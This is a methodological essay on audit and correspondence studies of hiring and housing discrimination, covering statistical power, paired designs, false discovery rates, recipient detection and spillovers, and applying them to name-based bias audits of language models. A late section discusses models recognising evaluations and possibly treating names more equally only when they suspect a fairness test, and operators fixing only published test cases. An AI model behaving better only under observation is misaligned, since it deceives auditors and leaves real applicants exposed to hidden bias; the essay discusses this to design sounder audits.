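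Here n is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs expected to be discordant, and δ is the gap the researchers want to detect. For a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The square roots are standard deviations of a pair's score, which is +1 or −1 if the pair is discordant and 0 if it is not. The variance of that score is d when there is no gap and d − δ² when the gap is δ.

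To detect a gap of 2.1 points, a study needs about 1,030 pairs if 5.8 percent of them are discordant, as they were for GPT-3.5-turbo, and about 3,560 if 20 percent are. If the researchers instead send each recipient a single request, and about 24 percent of requests succeed, they need about 6,500 requests for each version, or 13,000 in all. Because δ² is in the denominator, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many tests in either design.

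A sample that looks large can still be too small, as in Butler and Broockman's email study. Of their 4,859 emails, about 1,620 mentioned no party, roughly 810 for each name. The reply rates for the two names were 60.5 and 55.3 percent, and detecting a gap of that size with 80 percent power takes nearly 1,500 emails per name. With 810, this part of the experiment had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it. The researchers had already written to legislators in 44 states, so they could not have doubled the sample without emailing some offices twice.

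The same formula can be solved for the smallest gap that a finished study could reliably have found. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) does this for a comparison of two ways of choosing the video frames that an AI model sees before it answers a question. The two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 favoring one method and 17 the other. This near-even split is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well, because a study of this size reaches 80 percent power only for differences of 8.3 points or more. It would miss a true difference of less than about 5.8 points more often than not.

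The sample size is hard to plan because d is usually unknown until the responses arrive. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, give this as a reason for particular care. A small pilot can provide a first guess, which researchers can correct midway using a method that *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes for clinical trials. They count how many pairs so far are discordant, without looking at which way those pairs fell, and recalculate the sample size. Because they don't see the emerging result, they can't stop when it happens to look favourable.

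### When pairing saves tests

Vuolo and colleagues ran an audit in which 300 employers each heard from two applicants, one of whom disclosed a misdemeanour arrest. Sixty employers called both applicants, 174 called neither, 39 called only the applicant with the clean record, and 27 called only the one with the arrest. The callback rates differed by 4 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce (McNemar's statistic is 1.8). Since 22 percent of employers called only one applicant, a reliable test of a 4-point gap would have required about 1,080 employers.

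In their 2016 article, Vuolo and colleagues recommended sending applications in pairs when employers treat both applicants alike more than half the time, and singly otherwise. They qualified this rule in a chapter of the volume edited by Gaddis. By a slightly different approximation from Connor's, detecting a 5-point gap with 90 percent power takes 603 pairs if employers treat both applicants alike in 85 percent of pairs, and 2,305 if they do so in 55 percent. Single applications never require more than 2,100 per version for the same gap, so they require a smaller sample in the second case, even though employers treat both applicants alike in most pairs.

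Pairing saves tests only if two responses from the same employer agree more often than responses from two unrelated employers would. If about 24 percent of applications succeed, two unrelated employers will give the same answer about 63 percent of the time, mostly because both ignore the applicant. In the arrest-record audit, the paired responses agreed 78 percent of the time, compared with an expected 57 percent for unrelated employers, so pairing helped. The benefit can be large. In an example in Stata's manual, 100 pairs with success rates of 53 and 43 percent give 35 percent power if the correlation between paired responses is 0.2, and 87 percent if it is 0.8.

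Pairing improves precision only for the feature that differs within the pair. In the arrest-record audit, both applicants to each employer were of the same race, so race varied only between employers. Vuolo and colleagues compared pairs with single applications to twice as many employers in a simulation that held the number of applications fixed. Pairs gave a more precise estimate for the arrest record, but single applications gave a more precise one for race. Pairs also make it more likely that recipients notice the test or that one request changes the response to the other, and no sample-size formula accounts for these risks.

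Researchers who vary several features at once need fewer applications because they can use the same ones for every comparison. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, 2025) extends power calculations to such designs. These designs save the most applications when each version of a feature appears on half of them. If a feature appears on only a tenth, the estimate of its effect is much less precise.

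### Judging a single employer

These calculations all concern recipients on average. Finding out which companies discriminate requires testing the same company repeatedly, as Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) did in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They chose 108 very large US firms that regularly advertised entry-level jobs on their own websites and together employed about 15 million people. They aimed to sample 125 vacancies per firm, each in a different county, in five waves of 25. Each vacancy was to receive eight applications, sent as four pairs a day or two apart, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They also randomised sex, age and other details. Assistants filled in most of the forms by hand at first, and the team's own software did so later.

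The team sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs during 13 months of testing. Employers tried to contact about 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true average gap probably lies between 1.7 and 2.4 points. That gap is 9 percent of the Black contact rate. The gap in Boston and Chicago was much larger, at 50 percent, mainly because employers there contacted far fewer applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is almost the same as the field study's. Gao and colleagues call the model's gap larger, but they compare it with 1.6 points, which is not the field study's main estimate.

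The gap varied widely between firms, but the spread of the 108 estimates overstates the variation because each estimate includes sampling error. To correct for this, Kline and colleagues subtracted the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. The remaining standard deviation between firms was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. Comparing each firm with itself in other waves or other states gave similar figures, so the differences between firms were stable. They do not seem to come from the outside software that runs many hiring websites, since gaps varied little from one provider to another. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

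The average was even less informative for sex. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

Researchers can measure the behavior of a single firm by testing many of its vacancies, each of which serves as a separate small experiment. For each job, the researchers subtracted the contact rate for Black names from the rate for white names. The firm's gap is the average of these differences, and their spread from job to job gives its standard error. One company in the car sales and services industry had a gap of 9.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, which puts the gap almost five standard errors from zero. The job is the right unit of observation because one manager may have read all eight applications for a vacancy, so a thousand applications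 to one firm provide 125 observations.

Even if none of the 108 firms discriminated, testing each at the 5 percent level would flag about five by chance. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5 percent by the number of tests. It guards against even one false accusation but misses most of the real cases, and at most three firms would have met its standard. The researchers instead limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged firms that do not discriminate.

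Kline and colleagues started from each firm's p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For firms that do not discriminate, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most high p-values therefore come from such firms, and counting the high p-values gives an upper limit on how many of these firms there are. The limit was 39 percent, or about 42 of the 108 firms. The researchers then ranked the firms from lowest p-value to highest. The 23rd had a p-value of 0.0257. Among 42 firms that do not discriminate, about 42 × 0.0257 = 1.08 would have a p-value that low by luck, which is 4.7 percent of 23. The researchers therefore flagged 23 firms at a false discovery rate of 5 percent, expecting about one to be a mistake. Six of the 23 were among the eight car sales and services firms in the study.

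The count of 23 firms comes from one-sided tests, which can detect only discrimination against Black applicants. Two-sided tests, which can detect discrimination in either direction, flag 8 firms. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers found no sign that any firm favoured Black names. Computing the p-values by reshuffling the race labels within pairs raises these counts to 35 for one-sided tests and 24 for two-sided tests. The data leave little doubt that some large employers discriminate, but the number of firms flagged is open to argument.

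Estimates for flagged firms also tend to be too high, because some firms were flagged partly by chance. Kline and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each estimate towards the average for all firms, more strongly when the estimate was less precise. This reduced one firm's estimated gap from 5.1 to 3.5 points. Even with these corrections, the experiment cannot identify which vacancies were affected. The researchers could establish only that there was discrimination against Black names in at least 20 percent of the jobs at the 23 firms.

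### Thousands of answers from one model

Sending 83,000 applications took a large team more than a year. A language model can answer more requests than that in far less time. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) planned 1,490,400 requests, using 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each. Each of five models answered five requests about every version in each of two roles. Because so many requests share the same résumés and models, their total number is a poor guide to how much the study can establish about résumés, and an even poorer guide to how much it can establish about models, since it included only five.

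Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units, which makes results look more certain than they are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains how this happens with language models. A model's answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from its range of possible answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are, because the same trained network produced them all. Similarly, a researcher who interviewed one recruiter thousands of times would learn a lot about that recruiter but nothing about how recruiters differ.

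Repeating a request is useful if a model's answers vary at random. When the randomness setting is at zero, as it was in Gao and colleagues' test, asking again usually returns the same answer and adds no information.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much information is lost when observations come in clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies his formula, the design effect:

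$$\text{DEFF}=1+\rho(\bar n-1)$$

Here n̄ is the average number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. The GPT-3.5-turbo test used four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.3, and the 24,024 pairs would be equivalent to about 18,500 independent pairs. If the four pairs for a posting always gave identical results, they would be equivalent to only 6,006, and the statistic of 186 would fall to about 46, which would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

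Gao and colleagues checked this by resampling whole postings instead of single pairs. Their 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points. A calculation that ignores clustering by posting gives the same interval, probably because every pair had its own names and work history.

Names form clusters too. The study drew its first names from published lists with only a few dozen per race, so each name appeared hundreds of times. If a few names caused the gap, adding more postings would not reveal it. Kline and colleagues, who compiled one of those lists, tested for this among employers and found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex.

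The prompt is a more serious problem, because there was only one. Every answer followed the same instruction to act as a hiring manager. Suppose the researchers want to describe the model under the whole range of prompts that employers might write, and the true gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of σ_p. If they try k prompts with m pairs each, the standard error of the average gap is

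$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{km}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, about 24 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. Suppose, for illustration, that σ_p is 2 points. With one prompt and 24,024 pairs, the standard error is 2.0 points, and no number of extra pairs would make it smaller. With 20 prompts and about 1,200 pairs for each, it falls to 0.5 points, for the same number of requests. A researcher with only one prompt cannot even estimate σ_p, so the published interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points holds for that prompt alone.

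The measured effect of gender can depend on the role the prompt gives the model. In one part of their study, Keita and colleagues kept the descriptive wording the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. A male identity raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the prompt gave them the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when the role was a senior expert.

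Using several prompts helps only if they differ substantially. Twenty light rewordings of one instruction may all produce nearly the same gap, in which case they provide little more evidence than one. Some researchers therefore treat rewordings as a single unit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a language-model study from outside the audit literature, groups each question with its paraphrases and all their answers, reducing 195 rows of data in one measurement to 75 units. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) advises researchers to choose the unit of analysis before collecting data and to base the sample size on the number of independent units. They can then average the answers within each unit or use a statistical model that accounts for the clustering.

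### Many models, many chances of a false finding

Because queries are cheap, researchers also tend to make more comparisons. A researcher who tests fourteen unbiased models, each at the 5 percent level, has about an even chance of finding at least one "biased" model if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction lowers the cutoff for each model to 0.05/14, or 0.0036. In Gao and colleagues' results on race, two models, Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041), are no longer significant at that cutoff. Under the most common procedure for limiting the false discovery rate to 5 percent, Grok's result would remain significant but Gemini's would not. For Grok, however, the choice of correction matters less than the handling of unusable answers, which could account for its whole gap.

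Corrections like these cover only the tests that a researcher reports. A researcher who tries ten prompts, three models and two ways of reading the answers has sixty possible results and may publish the most striking one. Field researchers face the same temptation, but each new attempt takes them months. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance and applying a strict correction to those. The researcher should label other analyses "exploratory" and disclose every prompt, including those abandoned during development. *Qistas* builds a similar rule into its software. It tests hypotheses only on results pooled across subject areas, and it reports any group of fewer than 25 pairs as an "insufficient sample".

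Large samples also make trivial gaps statistically significant. At GPT-3.5-turbo's discordance rate, 24,024 pairs can detect a gap of 0.44 percentage points with 80 percent power, and a million pairs can detect a gap of 0.07 points. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap would matter to applicants, and report the confidence interval around their estimate, not just whether it excludes zero.

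### Choosing the unit for a claim about society

The right unit depends on what the researchers want to generalise to.

| Claim | What researchers need many of |
|---|---|
| This model, under this prompt, favours one group | Applications, postings and names |
| This model favours one group when employers use it | Prompts and settings that employers actually use |
| Language models on the market favour one group | Models, weighted by how much employers use them |
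| AI screening changes who gets interviews | Employers or vacancies, with and without the screening |

Kline and colleagues wanted to describe 108 particular firms, so they treated those firms as the whole population and calculated the standard error of 0.17 points from variation between jobs. To generalise to large employers they had not tested, they would also have had to include variation between firms, which by a rough calculation would have raised the standard error to about 0.25 points.

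Generalising in this way is harder for models. A set of fourteen is small, and several may come from the same developer or have learned from much the same text, so they are not a random sample. *GYROval* notes that with 11 to 20 models as the clusters, tests meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. The usual minimum is about 50 clusters. But if a few models handle most of the screening, auditors can test them all and report each one separately, as Kline and colleagues did with firms. They would have to repeat the tests after each update, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

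When employers differ in how they treat a group, an applicant whom one firm rejects unfairly may do better at the next. But if thousands of employers screen applications with the same model and similar prompts, the applicant faces the same preference at each one. Such wide use makes the gap matter more to society, but it does not make the estimate of the gap more precise.

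## When recipients notice, and when tests affect one another

Sending several requests to each recipient makes an estimate more precise, but only if the recipient treats each request as if it were the only one. A landlord who gets three similar emails in a month may suspect a test. An employer who likes one fictitious applicant may have no interview slot left for the next one, or for a real applicant. Researchers call it a spillover when one test request affects how a recipient treats another request. Suspicion and competition for slots can shift the response gap in opposite directions, and a design that removes one may not remove the other.

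### Recipients who suspect a test

Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, describe a pilot study that seems to have been spoiled because recipients detected it. The study tested whether American mortgage loan originators, who help customers get home loans, answer same-gender couples less often than different-gender couples. In late 2018 the researchers emailed 118 originators whose addresses they had found on bank websites and in public listings. Each originator received four emails, one a week, in random order. The senders were a man with a husband, a woman with a wife, a man with a wife and a woman with a husband, and each mentioned their spouse to signal their sexual orientation. The researchers counted any reply that came within two weeks and seemed to be written by a person.

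| Email | Replies to different-gender couples | Replies to same-gender couples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 42.9% | 27.9 points |
| Second | 73.7% | 50.8% | 22.9 points |
| Third | 72.1% | 60.4% | 11.7 points |
| Fourth | 26.2% | 42.9% | −16.7 points |

Across all 469 usable emails, same-gender couples were 11.4 percentage points less likely to get a reply, after adjustment for the week and the details of the email. The researchers then dropped the second email from a same-gender couple and everything sent after it, which raised the estimate to 15.6 points, though it was too uncertain to rule out zero. Dropping the remaining third-week emails as well raised it to 27.2 points. The first emails alone gave a similar but much noisier estimate. If the early emails are more accurate, the full sample understated the gap by more than half.

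Balfe and colleagues think many originators found it odd to hear from two same-gender couples within a month, because such customers are uncommon. The originators may then have taken care to answer same-gender couples, and by the fourth week they may have stopped answering most people.

The data fit this account without proving it. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 50 to 70 emails, so the gap could have narrowed over the first three weeks by chance. The drop in replies in the fourth week is much too large to be chance, but every originator got the fourth email on the same day, so the effect of a fourth email can't be separated from the effect of the date. The researchers give two different sets of dates for the study. In one, the last email went out on 10 December, when business may have been slowing for the holidays. But a seasonal slump should have affected both kinds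 of couple similarly, and replies to different-gender couples fell by 46 points while replies to same-gender couples fell by about 18. Originators who had answered three enquiries and never heard back might also have ignored a fourth out of fatigue, without suspecting anything.

*Testing for Discrimination against Lesbians of Different Marital Status* (Weichselbaumer, 2013) provides more direct evidence of detection. In Berlin, Weichselbaumer began by sending three applications to each office vacancy, from an unmarried heterosexual woman, a married heterosexual woman and a lesbian. The applicants had different names, photographs, schools and layouts. Even so, two of the first 100 or so firms noticed. One asked whether this was a test, and the other alerted the website that carried its advertisement. Weichselbaumer stopped sending three applications per vacancy, and from May 2011 sent each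 firm only one.

German employers had particular reasons to be wary. Rejected applicants had been able to sue for discrimination since 2006, and there was public debate about people who applied for jobs only to claim compensation. A study of applicants with Turkish names had also received wide press coverage in 2010.

When Weichselbaumer pooled the Berlin data from both designs, the single lesbian appeared to have a 10-point advantage over the single heterosexual woman. The advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether applications were sent alone or in sets of three. The sets had mainly hurt the single heterosexual woman, perhaps because suspicious employers wanted to look friendly to minorities. The sets thus created an apparent preference for the minority applicant rather than hiding a proven gap, since applications sent alone showed no clear discrimination in Berlin either.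 In Munich, where Weichselbaumer sent only one application per firm, lesbians received 11 to 12 points fewer callbacks than the single heterosexual woman, and nobody knows whether sets of three would have concealed that. She also did not randomly assign firms to the two designs. The sets went out first, so some of the difference between the designs may be due to timing.

A simple formula shows how detection distorts a result. Let s be the share of recipients who suspect a test, τ the gap among those who don't, and τₛ the gap among those who do. The study then measures

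$$G=(1-s)\,\tau+s\,\tau_s$$

Suppose unsuspecting recipients favour the majority sender by 10 points and 30 percent of recipients are suspicious. If the suspicious recipients ignore both senders, the measured gap is 0.7 × 10, or 7 points. If they favour the minority sender by 10 points to protect themselves, the gap falls to 4 points. Detection can also inflate the gap if an unusual detail makes only the minority sender's message look fake, and suspicious recipients discard it but answer the other. If this gives the majority sender a 40-point advantage among them, the measured gap rises to 19 points. The effect of detection depends on how suspicious recipients behave, so researchers' usual expectation that it shrinks the gap needs checking in each setting.

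Counting the recipients who complain gives only a minimum for s, since most people who suspect a test have no reason to mention it. A better check is whether the gap changes as recipients see more requests. In the experiment on 108 large American employers, Kline and colleagues found no significant change in the racial gap over five waves, and white applicants had the higher contact rate in 12 of 13 months. If head offices had detected the test and warned their branches, the gap should have changed. The check is less useful for detecting suspicion in a local manager who received eight applications for one vacancy within about a week, because each wave went to new vacancies.

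Researchers sometimes reveal the test themselves. In late 2020 a team sent two short emails from fictitious constituents to every member of the British House of Commons. Its ethics committee required it to tell the members afterwards and let them withdraw their data. *Measuring MPs’ Responsiveness* (Campbell and Bolet, 2021) reports that 161 of the 650 members withdrew. The disclosure came too late to affect the replies, but if members who had ignored the emails were more likely to withdraw, the 74 percent response rate among the rest is too high. The researchers could no longer check this. Members who now know of such tests may also behave differently in the next one.

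### Fictitious applicants as rivals

One application can affect another even when the employer suspects nothing, most obviously when the two compete for a limited number of interviews. If the employer gives the last slot to the white-named applicant, the Black-named applicant gets no call, even though the employer would have called her had she applied alone. Methodologists call this induced competition, because the study created the rival. It matters most when few other people apply, since the two fictitious applicants then make up a large share of the applicant pool.

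Strong candidates can also help the other applicants by persuading an employer that the batch deserves attention. An employer who sees several weak candidates may instead conclude that the advertisement has reached the wrong people, discard the whole batch and advertise elsewhere.

Either effect biases the usual matched design, because that design gives the two groups different rivals. If an employer receives two Black-named and two white-named applications, each Black-named applicant faces two white-named rivals and one Black-named rival. Each white-named applicant faces the reverse. A difference in their callback rates can therefore reflect a rival's name as well as the applicant's own. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, explains the problem and looks for it in existing experiments.

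In the notation of Phillips's 2017 working paper, the direct effect of the name is β, and δ is the fraction of that effect that spills over onto a rival. For a matched pair, the measured difference is

$$\text{measured difference}=\beta-\delta\beta$$

A hypothetical employer calls back 20 percent of white-named applicants when no rival applicant has a Black name, and having a Black name lowers an applicant's chance of a callback by 5 percentage points.

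| How a rival's Black name affects the white-named applicant | White-named callbacks | Black-named callbacks | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (δ = 0) | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Lowers callbacks by 1.5 points (δ = 0.3) | 18.5% | 15% | 3.5 points |
| Raises callbacks by 1.5 points (δ = −0.3) | 21.5% | 15% | 6.5 points |

Competition for slots thus exaggerates the gap, and shared judgement of the batch understates it.

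Phillips could not estimate δ directly from names in most studies, because in a balanced design the applicant's own name determines how many rivals have Black names. He instead used other details that researchers had randomised separately for each application. In the Boston and Chicago study these included the postal address, so some applicants happened to face fictitious rivals from richer neighbourhoods. In the working paper, doubling the median income of all the rivals' neighbourhoods raised an applicant's own callback rate by 4.6 percentage points. Across seven job and housing experiments in four countries, improving one applicant's details raised the other applicants' callbacks by about 31 percent as much as it raised that applicant's own (95 percent interval 13 to 49 percent).

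It is less certain that this finding applies to racial discrimination. Phillips calculated that correcting for the mix of rivals would raise measured discrimination by 30 percent on average (19 percent in the working paper). The calculation assumes that a racially distinctive name affects rival applicants in the same direction and proportion as an address, an age or a personality trait. One of the seven experiments, on rental housing, weakly tests that assumption. Applicants did worse when their rivals mentioned poor credit or smoking, but if anything they did better when their rivals had Black-sounding names. The racial gap was also larger with balanced names (6.7 points) than with independently assigned names (3.1 points), the opposite of what Phillips's correction predicts. The 6.7-point gap was statistically significant, but the 3.1-point gap, the difference between the two gaps and the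 effect of rivals' names were not, so the direction of the bias in tests of race is still unknown. Phillips estimated that settling the question for housing alone would take about 100,000 applications.

Future studies can avoid the problem more easily than past ones can correct for it. Researchers can send one application per vacancy, or send several and choose each name independently at random. With the second approach, some employers will receive four Black-named applicants and others none, but on average Black-named and white-named applicants will face the same competition. Kline and colleagues assigned applicants' sex this way, so a job could receive anywhere from zero to eight female applicants, although they kept race balanced within pairs. Independent assignment does not reduce the risk of detection, however, because the employer still receives just as many applications.

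### Costs to real applicants and constituents

Real applicants are not part of the researchers' comparison, so harm to them usually doesn't change the measured gap. Times Higher Education's *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* warns that fictitious applications may push real applicants out of the pool that employers call back. In the study by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted about 20,000 fictitious applicants. Some of those contacts probably did no harm to real applicants, because the employer could call someone else when the fictitious one didn't respond. Weichselbaumer cancelled interviews within a day to spare the company inconvenience, which may also have freed the slot for somebody else. But even a few days' delay can matter if the next candidate takes another job.

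Strong fictitious candidates could even help real applicants in the same batch, if they make the employer think better of all of them. Phillips's evidence comes only from how employers treated other fictitious applicants, so it can't show whether real applicants benefit.

To find out whether test applications affect real applicants' chances, researchers would need to randomly choose which vacancies receive them, then compare how real applicants fare at those vacancies and at the rest. This would require records from the employers or from the website that carries the advertisements. The same comparison would show whether a test delays replies to other people. Campbell and Bolet accept that their emails took staff time that would otherwise have gone to genuine constituents during a pandemic. They had limited the study to two short emails per member, partly to reduce the time taken.

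### Choosing how many requests to send

Sending more requests reduces random error but not bias, so a large study can produce a precise but wrong estimate. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error) for a hypothetical study in which half of all requests get a reply. It assumes that sending four requests to each recipient raises enough suspicion to shrink the measured gap by 3 points. For simplicity, it treats the four replies as independent.

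| Recipients | Typical error, one request each | Typical error, four requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |

The extra requests improve the estimate with 500 recipients, despite the bias they add, but make it worse with 2,000. Phillips found the same pattern when he simulated the choice between balanced and independently assigned names. In a study of 1,237 vacancies, independent assignment cut the average squared error to about a sixth of what it was under balancing. Balancing did better only below about 100 vacancies. These figures depend on his estimate of the bias.

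Some questions require several requests to each recipient. An average gap of 3 points may mean that all employers discriminate slightly or that a few discriminate heavily. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, show how sending several applications to each job helps distinguish these cases. If a few jobs discriminate heavily, more jobs will call every white-named applicant and no Black-named one than the average gap alone would suggest. Each additional application reveals more about how discrimination varies, which allowed Kline and Walters to calculate bounds on the share of jobs that discriminate. Researchers therefore still use designs with several requests. Nunley, Seals and Wang (2026) sent four applications to each of 9,220 advertisements for new college graduates, for a total of 36,880.

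Balfe and colleagues recommend sending each recipient either one request or one from each group. They would send three or four only to recipients who get a lot of similar mail, and only if the requests differ, arrive well apart and do not compete. In the large-employer study, Kline and colleagues never repeated a full name, email address or phone number at the same company, and they used a range of résumé layouts.

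Spacing out the requests also causes problems. In that study, 13 percent of the jobs closed or otherwise dropped out before receiving all eight applications. Longer gaps also make the season or the news more likely to change between requests, which is why the mortgage study is so hard to interpret.

The cleanest solution is to randomise the number of requests and their starting dates. For example, half of the mortgage originators could have received their first email in the fourth week, on the day the others received their fourth. Low reply rates in both halves that week would suggest a seasonal effect, while a low rate only among those who had already received three emails would suggest suspicion or fatigue. Researchers could also check whether the gap in treatment differed between the halves. This design could not separate suspicion from fatigue, but varying how similar the emails were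 would help, since four quite different enquiries should tire a recipient about as much as four near-copies while arousing less suspicion.

Such checks need large samples. If recipients are split into two halves, the difference between the gaps in each half has twice the standard error of a single gap estimated from the full sample. Detecting a change as large as the gap itself therefore takes four times as many recipients as detecting the gap, and detecting a change half that size takes sixteen times as many. If a small study finds no change, that is very weak evidence that recipients didn't notice the test. Sending each recipient a single request is often an easier way to guard against detection.

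### When the recipient is an AI model

Researchers can easily prevent competition between test requests when they send them straight to a language model. If each request starts a new session and the system keeps no memory, the model cannot compare Emily's application with Lakisha's. Spillovers return if researchers put both applications in one prompt, or if a product remembers earlier conversations. They are unavoidable when the system ranks candidates against one another. In that case, the whole list of applicants is the natural unit to randomise, since changing one name can change everyone else's rank.

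Detection is harder to rule out, because a model can recognise a test from a single request. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify the tests. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reported increased signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

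A model may recognise a fairness test without behaving differently in it. If it does treat the two names more equally when it detects a possible test, the formula for human recipients applies, and a gap near zero could reflect good behaviour under observation. Auditors can check for this by telling the model in a random half of the requests that it is taking part in a fairness audit. If the gap is smaller with the notice, the model's treatment of names depends on signs that it is being tested, and the gap measured without the notice may be too low as well. An unchanged gap is reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may have recognised the test in both halves.

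A test request sent through the ordinary product should be harder to recognise than a bare prompt asking for a yes or no on a résumé, because it arrives with the operator's own instructions, in the usual file format, among applications from real people. Needham and colleagues also found that both models and people recognised tests less well in chat conversations than in agent tasks, where the model takes actions with software tools. But they compared different kinds of task, so this finding does not show that the same test is harder to recognise inside a product.

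A hiring agent with web access may expose a test more easily, because it can look up an applicant's former employer or professional profile and find nothing. Employers who received applications by fax could not check these details as easily. Researchers can measure the risk of detection before an audit by mixing their invented applications with real ones, used with permission, and asking a separate copy of the model which are invented. If the copy does no better than chance, the applications themselves probably contain few clues. The copy should have the same tools as the product, or the check will miss whatever a search would reveal.

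### Operators, published tests and training data

The company that runs a system can detect a test even when the model doesn't. A new account that submits hundreds of near-identical résumés within an hour leaves an obvious pattern in the logs. The company could block the account or send its requests to a more carefully configured version of the system. Even without intending to mislead anyone, an engineer who reads about an audit may correct the behaviour only on the published examples and believe that the problem is solved.

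Auditors can check whether a repair is general by running the published examples alongside similar new ones they have kept private. If a system that showed a 4-point gap last year now shows none on the old résumés but still shows 4 points on the new ones, the operator has removed the gap only for the published examples. Spreading requests over many accounts and days makes the operator less likely to identify them and treat them differently, but it also slows the audit and may conflict with the product's terms of use.

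Published tests can also reach a model through its training data, even if nobody at the company acts on them. Models learn from large collections of text that are likely to include well-known research, and the experiment with Emily and Lakisha is among the best known in social science. Kline and colleagues based their list of first names on the one from that experiment, and later audits of language models have taken names from published lists. A model may therefore associate those names with studies of discrimination more strongly than it does other Black or white names.

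Having seen the answers to a mathematics test raises a model's score, but in a name audit the resulting bias could shrink the measured gap or widen it. A model that has learned the "right" result may show no gap with the famous names and still show one with less familiar names. A model could also have learned from reports of discrimination that employers reject applicants named Lakisha, and repeat the pattern when told to act as an employer. Researchers could test whether familiarity matters by drawing new names from birth records, checking how people perceive them, and comparing the results with those for the famous names.

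Keeping all the materials secret would prevent contamination but also stop other researchers from checking the work. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set after its final use and prepare another for the next audit. Adding a unique string of characters to the published files helps developers who look for it find and exclude those files.

### Human recipients in a world of AI-written mail

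Language models make it easy to write a convincing application or letter, so human recipients have more reason to doubt what they receive, whether or not a researcher sent it. In Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, Susan Lerner of the civic group Common Cause New York says politicians could start giving email less time and trust and focus more on meeting people in person. She is describing a possibility rather than a measured change, but the Berlin experience makes it plausible, since employers there had learned to look out for insincere applicants even when there were few of them.

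General suspicion would make correspondence studies harder to compare over time. Suppose offices once answered 60 percent of emails from white-named senders and 55 percent from Black-named senders, and distrust then halves both rates. The gap falls from 5 points to 2.5, although the offices' relative treatment of the two groups is unchanged. A researcher who reported only the gap might conclude that discrimination had declined. If recipients instead distrust only unfamiliar names, the gap could grow, and real people with those names would get fewer replies.

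Many recipients already check who is writing. Among the British MPs who stayed in Campbell and Bolet's study, 54 percent replied asking for a postal address. A real constituent can give one and go on to get help, but the researchers had decided not to follow up, so they could not observe what happened next. As such checks spread, tests with invented senders will reveal less about the service people eventually receive.

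Real senders avoid this difficulty. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* describes a British study in which constituents wrote to their own members of parliament to give their real opinions. They can prove where they live, and their letters do not waste an office's time on somebody who doesn't exist. But they are hard to recruit. Campbell and Bolet estimated that their own design would have needed 1,300 people, two in every constituency. If those people had written only as themselves, the study would have had to be even larger to include enough variety in class, ethnicity and party. It would also have lost the random assignment of those characteristics, because researchers can choose who writes but cannot change that person's background.

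## Giving matched applications directly to language models

Fictitious applications take up employers' time and may displace real applicants. Researchers avoid both problems in a model audit, where they give matched applications directly to a language model with a prompt they wrote themselves. Many teams have run model audits since 2023, and they disagree about which group the models favour. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from choices in the test that look like technical details.

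### From job posting to response gap

Gao and colleagues copied the experiment on 108 large employers as closely as they could. They began with 6,007 real US postings for entry-level jobs, which they found by searching job titles for words such as "analyst" or "assistant". For each posting they invented four pairs of applicants. Each pair had the same schools, grades, earlier jobs, age and gender, and only their names differed.

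A program then placed each applicant into a fixed prompt. The prompt began with instructions that the model was an HR manager screening applications and must answer with one lowercase word, "yes" if the applicant should get a phone interview or "no" if not. It then listed the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by the applicant's profile as a list of labelled fields.

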